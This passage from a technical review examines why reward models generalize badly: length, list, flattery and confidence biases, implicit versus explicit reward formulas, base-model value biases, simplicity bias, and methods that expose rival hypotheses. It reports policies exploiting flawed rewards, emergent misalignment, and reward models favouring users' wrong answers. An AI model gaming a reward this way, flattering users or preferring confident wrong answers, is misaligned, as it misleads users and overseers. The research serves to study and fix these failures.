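Revel and colleagues also had a language model rewrite 1 per cent of the pairs in a different style while keeping the meaning. Agreement with the human labels fell from 74 to 71 per cent. Only positive tone had a significant effect, and it was modest. When the preferred response became less positive, the odds that a correct ranking turned into a wrong one rose by a factor of 1.13.

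### Length, format, flattery and confidence since 2025

Newer reward models are much more accurate but still show these regularities, one of which has changed direction. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five models. Four are recent, including Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The fifth is an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, the same network as in *SEAL*.

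| Reward model | Correct answer beats wrong one | Same, correct answer padded | Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges | Agrees with a user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |
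| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |

The first two columns of figures concern school mathematics. Correct answers averaged 171 words, wrong answers 184, and padded correct answers 477. The old model couldn't tell right from wrong when the answers were similar in length, but it usually chose the right answer once that was the longer one. Padding the correct answers lowered the accuracy of the four recent models by between 7.5 and 25 points. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers. Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can create the reverse bias, which leads a model to prefer a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one. A person might also dislike a 477-word solution to a school problem, but would be unlikely to choose a wrong answer over it.

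A correlation between score and length does not by itself show that a model rewards length. Skywork-Llama-8B penalizes padding, yet its scores rise with length across the responses in RewardBench 2 (a correlation of 0.27). *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) suggests that part of the correlation is legitimate because longer responses often contain more information.

To test confidence, Fein and colleagues began an answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", which lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average. On school mathematics, the four recent models scored a wrong answer higher without a hedge than with one at least 94 per cent of the time. The flattery test counted only questions that the reward model answered correctly when the user offered no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, even the best model favored the user's answer about a quarter of the time.

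The best figures on format and several other features come from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), which tested four reward models trained on one public collection of comparisons and three commercial language models acting as judges. GPT-4o rewrote responses to add one feature at a time, and people compared the two versions. Overall, the models favoured the version with a list 89.5 per cent of the time and the wordier version 60.1 per cent of the time. People liked lists too, so the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15 per cent of those pairs. For jargon and vague writing, they disagreed on more than half.

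Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the same features in the reward models' training data. When only one of two responses had a list, raters had chosen the one with the list 65.5 per cent of the time. For jargon, the figure was only 54.4 per cent. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if nothing else distinguished the responses, the best-fitting score gaps would be 0.64 points for a list and 0.18 for jargon. Even a gap of 0.18 puts the response with jargon first whenever two responses are otherwise equal, so a reward model can favour jargon in nearly every controlled pair without having exaggerated the pattern in its data. Best-of-n selection will then pick jargon every time the candidates are otherwise equal, although raters chose it only slightly more than half the time.

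The raters may have been responding to something other than jargon. On the rewritten pairs, where little else differed, people's choices correlated slightly negatively with the five added features (−0.12 on average), while a strong reward model's choices correlated positively (0.36). In ordinary data these features probably accompany something raters want, such as expertise.

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, September 2026) reports results for five reward models on human comparisons in which style conflicts with the preferred answer. Their accuracy averaged 32.8 per cent, where chance is 50, and ranged from 20.3 to 50.7. Because the test set is built from conflicts, a model that gives weight to style will score badly even if style is usually good evidence, so these figures don't give the error rate in normal use. The effect on a trained policy was smaller. Training a 4-billion-parameter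 Qwen model against one of the five lengthened its answers from 274 to 331 words, while their quality, as rated by Claude Sonnet 5, rose only from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10.

High benchmark accuracy doesn't rule out these habits, because the benchmarks contain the same regularities. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for superficial features that predict the labels. It found that an apologetic refusal almost perfectly predicts the preferred response in the safety section, and that headings help predict it in the factuality section.

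### Ordinary features, but not always correlated ones

In these errors, reward models seem to pick up ordinary features. It is less clear that those features happened to track preference in the labelled data.

Length, lists, hedges, flattery and joint speed are all ordinary features, and none of the reward models above was found to reverse its ranking at an arbitrary word count. But researchers mostly test for features they already suspect. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a more open search, in which a program proposed explanations for one reward model's choices on 50 pairs of responses and kept those that survived tests on altered text. Six remained, including redundant elaboration, polished or prestigious language, and uncertainty expressed in numbers, though the search could find only features that can be described in words.

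At least one known regularity is hard to describe. For each response, Fein and colleagues calculated how probable it was under one language model relative to a panel of others, which measures how much the response reads like that model's own writing. All five reward models' scores correlated with this measure, by about 0.1 on average in absolute value and by 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Readers can't easily see this property in a text, much as people can't see the image features that Buckner discusses. Still, it is a single graded quantity, defined the same way for compared and uncompared responses.

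The second half of the claim, that the features tracked preference in the labels, fits the spoon, the spinning arm and the lists in Bharadwaj and colleagues' data. It doesn't fit the lists that ensembles favoured, which were equally common among preferred and rejected replies, or eloquence in *SEAL*, which training on the comparisons made less important. The evidence for it is weak for GENIES personas. In these last three cases, the regularity seems to have come at least partly from what the network learned before training on the comparisons.

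### When the data force an exception

A few counterexamples to a simple rule should show whether networks learn gated rules only when the data leave no alternative. Clymer and colleagues ran such a test. The better response was always the shorter one in one of their source datasets and always the longer one in the target dataset. They replaced some of the 650 training pairs with pairs from the target.

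In most of the shifts Clymer and colleagues tested, six such pairs were enough to change the model's behaviour on the target completely, but they were not enough for length. Even when the better response was longer in 10 per cent of the pairs, the model still favoured short responses in new pairs, although its training loss had fallen almost to zero. It had therefore fitted about 65 exceptions without losing its general preference for short responses. Clymer and colleagues suggest that it may have memorized them. If so, it had learned a gated rule, "shorter is better, except in these cases", where the exception covers only the training examples that contradicted the preference. This is direct evidence that reward models can learn gated rules when training examples contradict a simpler rule, but it is a single result from one 2023 model.

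Experiments on policies give some indirect support. Language models trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving harmful advice in one field, often start to misbehave in unrelated situations, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. A gated rule, "misbehave only on this kind of task", would fit the training data just as well. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule to look for models that fit the training data equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong examples. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the broad misbehaviour is brittle and depends on minor properties of the data, including response length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes why models generalize so broadly as an open question.

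Evidence from one production system is mixed. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets the company audited, this reward tended to score outputs with creature words higher than outputs without them. The reward applied only when the prompt asked for that personality, and this condition was visible in the training data. Yet during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt as in samples with it.

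The gate still had some effect. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output. So the policy had largely tied the habit to the prompt, though the habit also appeared without it. OpenAI adds that reusing the model's outputs as training data may have spread the habit further.

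### Grue without the arbitrary switch

A reward model's typical error is to reward a trait such as confidence everywhere, rather than to behave well up to an arbitrary boundary and then reverse, as Goodman's example would suggest. A developer who looks for such a reversal will probably not find one, and will miss the typical error.

The underdetermination is the same, though, as Clymer and colleagues' length data show. Standard fine-tuning on pairs in which the shorter response was always better produced a model that, by the published figures, was right on well under a fifth of the pairs in which the longer response was better. A different method, which learned from the same training pairs by comparing the network's average internal activations for better and worse responses, was right on roughly 60 per cent.

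Ordinary rival hypotheses, such as "longer responses are better", are also harder to dismiss than grue. Goodman's entrenchment test excludes grue, but people have long judged answers by length, fluency and confidence, so those predicates are well entrenched. The test would exclude a hypothesis on which preferences reverse at 2,000 words, but it wouldn't exclude the hypotheses behind the errors that reward models actually make.

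## How pretraining and architecture decide between rival hypotheses

Researchers can isolate a source of inductive bias by keeping the comparisons fixed and changing one other thing. One of the smallest such changes is to the formula that turns a language model's output into a score.

### Two formulas for the score

In most reward models, the language model converts the prompt and response into a hidden representation h(x, y), which is a long list of numbers. The final layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

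r(x, y) = u · h(x, y).

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, call this an explicit reward model. They compare it with an implicit reward model, which has no extra layer. Its score depends on how much more probable training has made the response:

r(x, y) = β · ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

Here π is the language model in training, π_ref is a copy made before training, and β is a fixed coefficient. *Direct Preference Optimization* trains policies through this formula, so every policy it produces is also a reward model. Both kinds of reward model can start from the same language model and learn from the same comparisons with the same Bradley–Terry loss.

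To find out how the two kinds extrapolate, Razin and colleagues calculate how one training step on a comparison changes the score of some other response. They assume that the hidden representations stay fixed and only the last layer of weights changes. For an explicit model, the score of a new response y to a prompt x changes by

η · g · h(x, y) · (h⁺ − h⁻),

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the representations of the preferred and rejected training responses, η is the learning rate, and g is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong choice. Suppose representations contain only two numbers, (1, 0) for the preferred response and (0, 1) for the rejected one. A paraphrase of the preferred response, at (0.9, 0.2), gains in proportion to 0.9 − 0.2, or 0.7. Its score rises even if it has no word in common with the response that the rater saw.

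An implicit model is more sensitive to the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a response. Suppose the language model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.5, "Sure" 0.3, "No" 0.1 and "Nope" 0.1, and a rater prefers "Yes" to "No". A training step raises the logit of "Yes" (its raw score before conversion to a probability) and lowers that of "No", each by a small amount δ. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the log-probability of "Sure" falls by about 0.4δ, although "Sure" means the same as the answer the rater preferred. In longer responses, the effects of many pairs of tokens add up. Razin and colleagues conclude that, if the wording differs enough, training can lower the score of a response similar in meaning to the preferred one, or raise the score of a response similar in meaning to the rejected one.

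Their theorem covers the simplest case, with fixed representations and training responses that are each one token long. If both kinds of model can fit the training comparisons, gradient descent brings both to perfect accuracy on them. But the implicit model's accuracy stays at exactly 0.5 on pairs of tokens that never appeared as training responses, however long training lasts. In the example above, "Sure" and "Nope" both lose 0.4δ, so their scores stay tied, which counts as half right. The explicit model's weights approach the direction of the max-margin separator, the shortest weight vector that gives every training comparison a gap of at least 1. The model therefore eventually ranks any new pair correctly if this separator does. If the language model represents "Sure" much as it represents "Yes", and "Nope" much as it represents "No", the explicit model gets the new pair right.

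Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts that ask whether the reader agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses expressing agreement, which were always preferred, and four expressing disagreement. They then trained explicit and implicit reward models from each of four small language models. Both kinds had an accuracy of 1.0 on the original responses, for both training prompts and new ones. On paraphrased responses, the explicit models still scored 1.0, but the implicit models scored about 0.02.

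Random guessing would have scored 0.5, so the implicit models had learned a rule that ranked nearly every paraphrased pair in the wrong order. The data contained only eight responses, so "expresses agreement" and "contains these words" fit the comparisons equally well, and which rule a model learned depended on the formula for its score.

Larger datasets gave less extreme results. The table shows average accuracy for six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

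| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New examples from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New examples from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | A different mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
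| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models did better when the test responses were similar in meaning to the training responses but worded differently. Razin and colleagues think this also explains the first row, since new responses from the same dataset are never worded quite like the old ones. But when models trained on chat judged mathematics and code, the implicit ones were ahead by 10 points, for reasons Razin and colleagues leave open. A developer who chooses the explicit formula therefore gets a model that handles changes of wording better but may do worse when the subject changes.

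Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model can learn to recognize good responses without learning to write them, so the greater difficulty of writing them doesn't explain why implicit models do poorly. An implicit model can score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one while making correct answers at most e^(δ/β) times as probable as before. If δ equals β, that factor is about 2.7, so a negligible probability stays negligible. They also trained implicit and explicit models to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. The implicit models picked the valid route 99.3 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the explicit ones, but never wrote a valid route themselves.

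### What the base model contributes

An explicit reward model generalizes through its hidden representations, which come mostly from pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues showed that pretraining matters by varying its random seed. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked instead for systematic differences between base models from different developers.

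The researchers tested ten leading open reward models, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3 family. Each model scored one-word answers to 54 versions of a question, half asking for the best thing in the world and half for the worst. The answers included 263 words from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of value. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships.

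On the question about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, so a mere preference for familiar words can't explain it. The differences were moderate, about 0.4 standard deviations. Christian and colleagues also compared scores for every token the vocabularies share. The ten highest-scoring tokens included, on average, five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama-based models.

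These ten models came from several developers and differed in their training data, so the comparison alone doesn't establish the cause. The base models provide better evidence, because the same pattern appears in the probabilities that Gemma and Llama give to these words before any reward training, in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions.

Christian and colleagues then used the implicit reward formula to compare Llama with Gemma, treating Llama as though it were a version of Gemma that had been trained on a reward. Up to a constant, that reward is the logarithm of the ratio of Llama's probability for a token to Gemma's. They weighted it by the average of the two probabilities, because otherwise tokens that neither model would ever write can dominate the ranking. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the reward was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love"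 in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

In the controlled test, researchers trained new reward models from Llama (3 billion parameters) and Gemma (2 billion) with the same comparisons and settings. The two models' rankings of agency and communion words differed most at the start. The gap narrowed over the first few thousand steps, as scores rose for words such as "choice" in the Gemma-based model and "families" in the Llama-based model. The rankings settled about a third of the way through training on 77,000 comparisons, but a gap remained.

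Christian and colleagues repeated the test with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another dataset. The source of the data made little difference, but the amount did. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of the gap between Llama and Gemma. Reward models built on a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen, favoured communion more strongly than Gemma's. They still differed from the Llama and Gemma models at the largest amount of data, and in the run with 77,000 comparisons the gap did not narrow at all.

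A gap also remained between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. However, those models keep the language model's original output layer, and their training loss includes a term that preserves the ability to generate text. This may also preserve the base model's preferences, which would weaken the evidence. The controlled runs have a similar limitation because they trained small added matrices instead of all the original weights, and full training might erase more of the base model's influence.

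A grue-like hypothesis by definition fits the comparisons as well as its rival, so a difference that more comparisons remove isn't grue-like. The gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed, which suggests that the comparisons carried some information about these words, probably indirectly, since few raters ever choose between "Love" and "Freedom". The base model's influence should last longer where comparisons carry less information. It is also unclear whether either ranking is a mistake, because most designers have no intended reward for answers about the greatest thing ever. But the base model presumably also affects choices where designers care about the answer. The eloquence bonus in *SEAL*, for example, was present before training on the comparisons in question.

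### Measuring simplicity bias

Even a network that starts from random weights favours some rules over others. Researchers usually describe this as simplicity bias, a tendency to learn simple rules when complex ones fit equally well, but they disagree on what "simple" means. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists several definitions, including the number of straight pieces in a decision boundary, the number of parameters a network needs, and the length of the shortest program that computes the rule. Paren expects these measures to agree in most practical cases.

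Paren takes a related approach from a 2024 paper by Katherine Hermann and colleagues, which separates two properties of a feature without defining simplicity. Predictivity is how often the feature agrees with the label. Availability is how easily a network can extract and use the feature. A correlated-feature rival is as predictive as the intended reward on the labelled data, so availability determines which of the two the network learns.

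Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured the bias directly in networks small enough to analyse thoroughly. Each network took seven yes-or-no inputs and gave a yes-or-no answer, so its behaviour can be fully described by a string of 128 bits, one for each combination of inputs. The researchers drew random weights 100 million times, recorded each network's string, and measured the string's complexity by how much a standard compression method could shorten it. The probability of a string fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose.

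Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs. About 2 × 10¹⁹ rules fit any such training set perfectly and differ on the other 64 inputs. A learner that chose among these rules at random would do no better than chance on the untrained inputs, but the networks predicted them well if the true rule was simple. To check that simplicity bias was responsible, they weakened it by starting some networks from more widely spread random weights. Those networks fit the training data just as well but did significantly worse on simple rules. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex rules.

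Mingard and colleagues also used random weights to predict how complex the rules found by training would be. They multiplied the probability that random weights produce a rule of each level of complexity by a measure of how well rules at that level fit the data. The result closely matched what gradient descent found, so most of the bias in these networks is present before training starts. Depth may strengthen this bias. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarizes earlier controlled experiments in which deeper networks were more likely to use shortcuts.

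A bias of this form counts heavily against any particular gated rival. If each extra bit of complexity halves a rule's probability, a gate that takes 20 bits to describe makes the rule about a million times less probable. This fits the fact that no reward model is known to reverse its rankings at an arbitrary word count. But the number of possible rules roughly doubles with each extra bit, and Mingard and colleagues found that the two effects nearly cancel, so random weights are about equally likely to produce a rule at each level of complexity. A million gated rivals that each need 20 extra bits would together be about as probable as the single rule without a gate. Simplicity bias could therefore make each gate very improbable and still leave a fair chance that a reward model has one somewhere. This argument is only rough, because a pretrained language model starts from weights that are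 very different from random ones.

### How a simple feature suppresses a complex one

Simplicity bias does the most harm when the intended rule is the complex one. In 2020 Harshay Shah and colleagues built a dataset of double images. One class paired a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, and the other paired a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class. According to *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), every network they trained relied entirely on the digit. Replacing the vehicle did not change the prediction, and neither larger networks nor ensembles solved the problem.

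The 2026 work also found that such networks do generally learn the vehicle, which was among the leading components of what the trained networks had learned. A network can apparently learn a complex feature but hardly use it in its output. A reward model might therefore represent accuracy even where its score follows length.

The usual explanation for the suppression is gradient starvation. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) summarizes the theory, in which the network's final response to one feature gets weaker as the other feature gets stronger. This could happen in a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, because the size of each training step is proportional to g, the probability that the model gives to the response that the rater rejected. At the start, with equal scores, g is 0.5. If the model then learns to reward length, and length alone produces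 a gap of 4 points in favour of the preferred response, g falls to 0.018. The same comparison then pushes the model towards accuracy about 28 times more weakly, although accuracy predicts the rater's choice just as well.

Counterexamples change this quickly. Suppose the shorter response is better in 2 per cent of the comparisons, and the model scores the longer one 4 points higher in each of them. Then g is 0.982 on those comparisons, and together they contribute slightly more to the training signal than the other 98 per cent. This may partly explain why six counterexamples were enough in most of Clymer and colleagues' distribution shifts. The network still might not learn the intended rule, because it can also reduce the loss by memorizing the exceptions.

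Networks can rely on a simple feature even when a more complex one predicts the label better. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts* reports that, on images in which texture matters most, networks learned from a few coarse patterns although fine detail was more predictive. Paren found something similar with artificial data in which each feature was a parity, which is whether an unknown subset of bits contains an odd number of ones. Parities over more bits are harder to learn. Five easy features each matched the label 60 per cent of the time, and one hard feature always matched it. With 8,000 examples, networks reached about 99.9 per cent training accuracy but mostly failed to use the hard feature once it spanned ten or more bits. If the easy features' errors are independent, a majority vote among the five is right only 68 per cent of the time, so the networks must have memorized much of the rest.

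Paren compared Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, with plain multi-layer networks. The Transformers handled wrong labels better but had more trouble with complex features. With an unlimited supply of fresh examples, the plain networks got better at using the hard feature, while the Transformers often got worse. Resistance to wrong labels helps in reward modeling because human labels are noisy, but trouble with complex features is a drawback because the intended reward is probably complex. The Transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings, so architecture may not explain the whole difference. In an easier, two-feature test, both kinds of network always used the better feature when given at least 80,000 examples.

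The order of training can also matter, though the evidence here comes from reinforcement learning agents, not reward models. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach objects in mazes. They found that shape usually influenced the agents' later choices more than colour, and that goals from a first stage of training persisted and inhibited new ones. A simple model of how training changes the value of each feature predicted much of the agents' behaviour with unfamiliar objects. This held for agents trained in two stages even when the researchers had fitted the model only to agents trained in one.

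### How far the bias can be predicted before training

The most precise predictions so far come from Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They treat a learner as if it were looking for the shortest description of its training labels. The description has two parts, the rule itself and the corrections needed where the rule predicts badly. For N examples, its length is

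L + N · D,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and D is the average number of extra bits per example, compared with perfect knowledge of the label probabilities. With little data, the cheapest rule to describe wins. With more data, a complex rule wins if it predicts better. Suppose the complex rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.1 bits per example. The learner should then switch to it at 10,000 examples.

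Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to tell small handwritten digits from large ones. Colour was an easy but unreliable clue, and the shape of the digit was the intended one. They calculated the dataset size at which networks should switch from colour to shape, then trained networks on datasets of many sizes to check. They ran a second set of tests with a watermark that predicted the label well but was hard to learn. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change.

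A grue-like hypothesis fits the labelled distribution as well as the intended reward does, so under the formula the more complex of the two saves nothing per example. If the intended reward takes even one more bit to describe, the learner never switches to it, however large the dataset.

More data can even make a network generalize worse. In the watermark tests, networks with a moderate amount of data relied on the digit's shape, but with more data they switched to the watermark, which failed once its link to the label changed. A reward model might similarly learn to recognize which dataset a comparison came from and apply the habits of that dataset's raters. The designers would want the simpler rule in that case, so simplicity bias helps them until the dataset gets too large.

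The description length L depends on the learner. Marty and colleagues estimate it by training the same kind of network on data in which only one feature predicts the label, then adding up the extra loss before the network has learned that feature. A feature is simple if the network learns it from few examples. A rule that is complex for an untrained network can therefore be simple for a pretrained one. Agreement with a statement, for instance, is a complicated property of a string of letters, but a language model may already represent it so clearly that a final layer can learn it from eight responses. It is a separate question whether a rule's simplicity for a particular network is a reason to trust it.

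Marty and colleagues tested this account only on small image classifiers that started from random weights, though nothing in it is specific to images. Predictions for reward models are rougher. The probabilities that Llama and Gemma gave to agency and communion words correctly predicted which reward models would favour which words, and a developer can check such probabilities before collecting any comparisons. They didn't predict how many comparisons would close the gap, since roughly 100,000 were enough for one pair of base models but not for Qwen.

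When the representations are fixed, Razin and colleagues' theorem identifies the ranking that an explicit reward model will approach, which is the one given by the max-margin separator. In their agreement test, this separator ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly for instruction-tuned language models and about 97 per cent for raw pretrained ones, even though training also changed the representations. But finding the separator requires the training comparisons and much the same calculation as training the final layer, so the theorem predicts the ranking only in a limited sense.

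Developers could extend Marty and colleagues' method by measuring how quickly a given base model learns to recognize length, list format or agreement with the user. This would show in advance which of these features the reward model is likely to pick up if the comparisons don't separate them from quality. But someone would first have to name the feature and build data that isolate it. In Tien and colleagues' Reacher task, for example, a developer would have had to suspect joint speed before seeing the arm spin.

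## Tests and training methods meant to rule out rival hypotheses

A comparison can rule out a rival hypothesis only if the rival and the intended reward predict different choices. Suppose raters compare a short good answer with a long bad one, where quality favours the first by 2 points and length favours the second by 2. Raters who follow quality pick the good answer 88 per cent of the time, and raters who follow length pick it 12 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, each choice of the good answer multiplies the odds on quality by 0.88/0.12, or about 7.4, and each choice of the bad one divides them by the same amount. If the good answer wins four comparisons out of five, the odds rise about 400-fold.

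The useful question about any test or training method is therefore which hypotheses it separates.

### Pairs that set two features against each other

The simplest method is to write comparisons in which a suspected feature favours the worse response. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, the 2025 benchmark RM-Bench includes pairs in which the worse response has the more favourable length or formatting. A reward model that relies on style gets these pairs wrong, even if it does well on other comparisons.

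RRM, a training method from the same year, builds such pairs without asking a rater. It matches each prompt with responses written for other prompts and labels those responses as losing. A long, neatly formatted response then wins under one prompt and loses under another, so neither length nor formatting alone can predict the labels. This separates the intended reward from every rival that ignores the prompt, including rivals nobody has thought of. It doesn't rule out a reward for flattery, because whether a response agrees with the user's opinion depends on the prompt.

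Zifan Wang and colleagues (2026) used a program to propose features that Skywork-Llama-8B, the leaderboard model that penalized padding in Fein and colleagues' tests, might wrongly reward. They rewrote responses to add each feature while keeping the length the same, then compared the reward model's preferences with those of a strong language model. For 10 of the 17 features, the reward model favoured responses with the feature while the language model disfavoured them. These features included triple spaces between words, a made-up quotation from a named official, and invented supporting details. They warn that a policy trained against the reward model won't necessarily learn all of these features.

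### Altered responses as a guide to training

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, June 2026) uses altered responses during training. For each labelled comparison, a program rewrites the preferred response by fixed rules that remove surface features such as formatting, padding and stock phrases but keep the content. Automatic checks discard rewrites that differ too much from the original or, in mathematics and code, lose key elements such as numbers. The prompt and the rejected response stay the same.

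The reward model in training then scores the rewrites. Let m be the gap between the preferred and the rejected response, and mₖ the gap when rewrite k replaces the preferred response. The comparison's sensitivity is

s = average of |m − mₖ| + μ · (share of rewrites with mₖ below 0),

where μ sets an extra penalty for rewrites that reverse the ranking. Training multiplies the comparison's Bradley–Terry loss by a weight of 1 − s, or by 0.1 if 1 − s is lower than that. Suppose the gap is 1.5 with the original response and 1.2 and 0.9 with two rewrites. The average change is 0.45, so the comparison gets a weight of 0.55. If another comparison's gap falls from 0.8 to −0.3 once the formatting is gone, its weight drops to the minimum.

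Liu and colleagues trained reward models from two Qwen models on the same public comparisons, with and without the weights. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Style favours the better response in the easy part of RM-Bench and the worse one in the hard part.

| Reward model | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, normal | RM-Bench, hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, ordinary training | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 | 63.5 |
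| 4 billion parameters, DynaCF | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 | 66.1 |
| 8 billion parameters, ordinary training | 90.3 | 76.6 | 49.8 | 67.9 |
| 8 billion parameters, DynaCF | 90.4 | 78.0 | 54.4 | 68.0 |

The gains are largest on the hard pairs, where they should be. But chance accuracy on those pairs is 50%, so the smaller model only rose from below chance to chance, and the larger one ended slightly above chance.

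When Liu and colleagues calculated the weights only once, before training, the smaller model's accuracy on the hard pairs fell to 38.5 per cent, lower than with ordinary training. They explain that a reward model doesn't yet rely on any shortcut at that point, so its responses to the rewrites don't show which comparisons will lead it to rely on one later.

DynaCF adds no labels. It gives more weight to comparisons that the model can already get right without surface features, so the data must contain such comparisons. If every preferred response had headings and no rejected one did, all the comparisons would be about equally sensitive to headings, and lowering all their weights would do little more than shrink the loss. A new label saying that a response and its plain version are equally good would count directly against the heading hypothesis, but the method never uses the rewrites as labelled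 examples. DynaCF also covers only features that its rules remove from preferred responses. Liu and colleagues tested the reward models on benchmarks but did not train a policy against them.

### Searching for rivals without naming them

An older method, for image and text classifiers, searches for rival hypotheses automatically. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) trained one network with several final layers, called heads. Every head must predict the training labels, while a second loss term pushes the heads' predictions on unlabelled examples from the new distribution towards statistical independence. Rewarding disagreement would not work as well, because one head could use the same features as another and give the opposite answer on every new case.

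Suppose the training pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand. One head may learn to recognize the animal and another the background, so their predictions differ for a cow in a desert. The method ranks the unlabelled examples by how much the heads' predictions differ, has a person label the top few, and keeps the head that gets the most of them right.

In one test, every waterbird in the training pictures appeared over water and every landbird over land. On the worst combination of bird and background, the chosen head was right 82.4 per cent of the time, against 34.8 per cent for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. Choosing the better member of the ensemble in the same way raised its accuracy only to 36.0 per cent, so nearly all the gain came from training the heads to differ. On Harshay Shah's double images, where ordinary networks rely on the digit and ignore the vehicle, the method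 exceeded 75 per cent accuracy while the alternatives did no better than chance. A single label was enough to pick the right head.

The method isn't always the best choice. On a set of celebrity photographs where the misleading feature usually, but not always, predicted the label, its accuracy on the worst group was 55.0 per cent, while an earlier method reached 81.1 per cent when its designers tuned it with group labels.

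Teney and colleagues use a different method to make models diverge, requiring that small changes to an input affect each model in unrelated ways. They stress that one cannot choose among the resulting models by their accuracy on the original data. Choosing requires outside information, such as labels from the new distribution or an expert's knowledge of the task.

Lee and colleagues did not test reward models, but their method would be easy to apply to them. The heads would be several scoring layers on one base model, and the policy would supply unlabelled outputs in any quantity. Raters' labels are noisier than the labels in these experiments. If two heads disagree about every selected pair and a rater is right three times in four, the majority of 19 labels picks the better head 99 per cent of the time. That is still far fewer labels than the tens of thousands of comparisons in a typical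 training set. However, the heads can only be as different as the search makes them, and with two heads, a third rule that also fits the labels may never appear.

### Labelling the policy's own outputs

Developers can also use the policy to find rival hypotheses. They train it against the reward model, ask raters to compare its new outputs, add these comparisons to the data, retrain the reward model and repeat.

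This puts the labels where the reward model's mistakes have the most effect. In the earlier example, a penalized policy raised a bad response from one in a million to half of its output. Raters who compare pairs from the original policy almost never see that response. Raters who compare pairs from the optimized policy see it in three quarters of them. Half of all pairs from the optimized policy set it against a different response, and these comparisons can show that the reward model is wrong.

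Each round distinguishes the intended reward only from the rival that the policy has just exploited. If 300 rare styles each have a 1 per cent chance of a badly inflated score, there will be three such errors on average, and a few rounds could remove them all. With 30,000 styles, the average would be 300 errors. Estimating the rounds this way also assumes that retraining fixes one error without creating another, and *Reward Bias Substitution* gives reasons to doubt that.

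### Correcting one feature

In that paper, published in May 2026, Max Lamparth and colleagues study what happens when developers find a bias in a reward model and remove it. They start with a list of measurable features φ₁, φ₂ and so on, such as length, confidence and flattery, and approximate the learned reward as a weighted sum:

r̂ ≈ g₁φ₁ + g₂φ₂ + …

The weights come from the best linear fit on the audit distribution, the prompts and responses developers use to measure a reward model's biases and accuracy. A single-feature correction is any change to the reward that brings one of these weights closer to zero. The standard correction subtracts the feature's whole contribution, g₁φ₁, from every score.

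After this subtraction, the weight on length is exactly zero on the audit distribution, and the other weights are unchanged. A developer who checks the corrected reward model for length bias on the same data will find none, because the correction guarantees that result. The policy's responses, however, will come from a different distribution.

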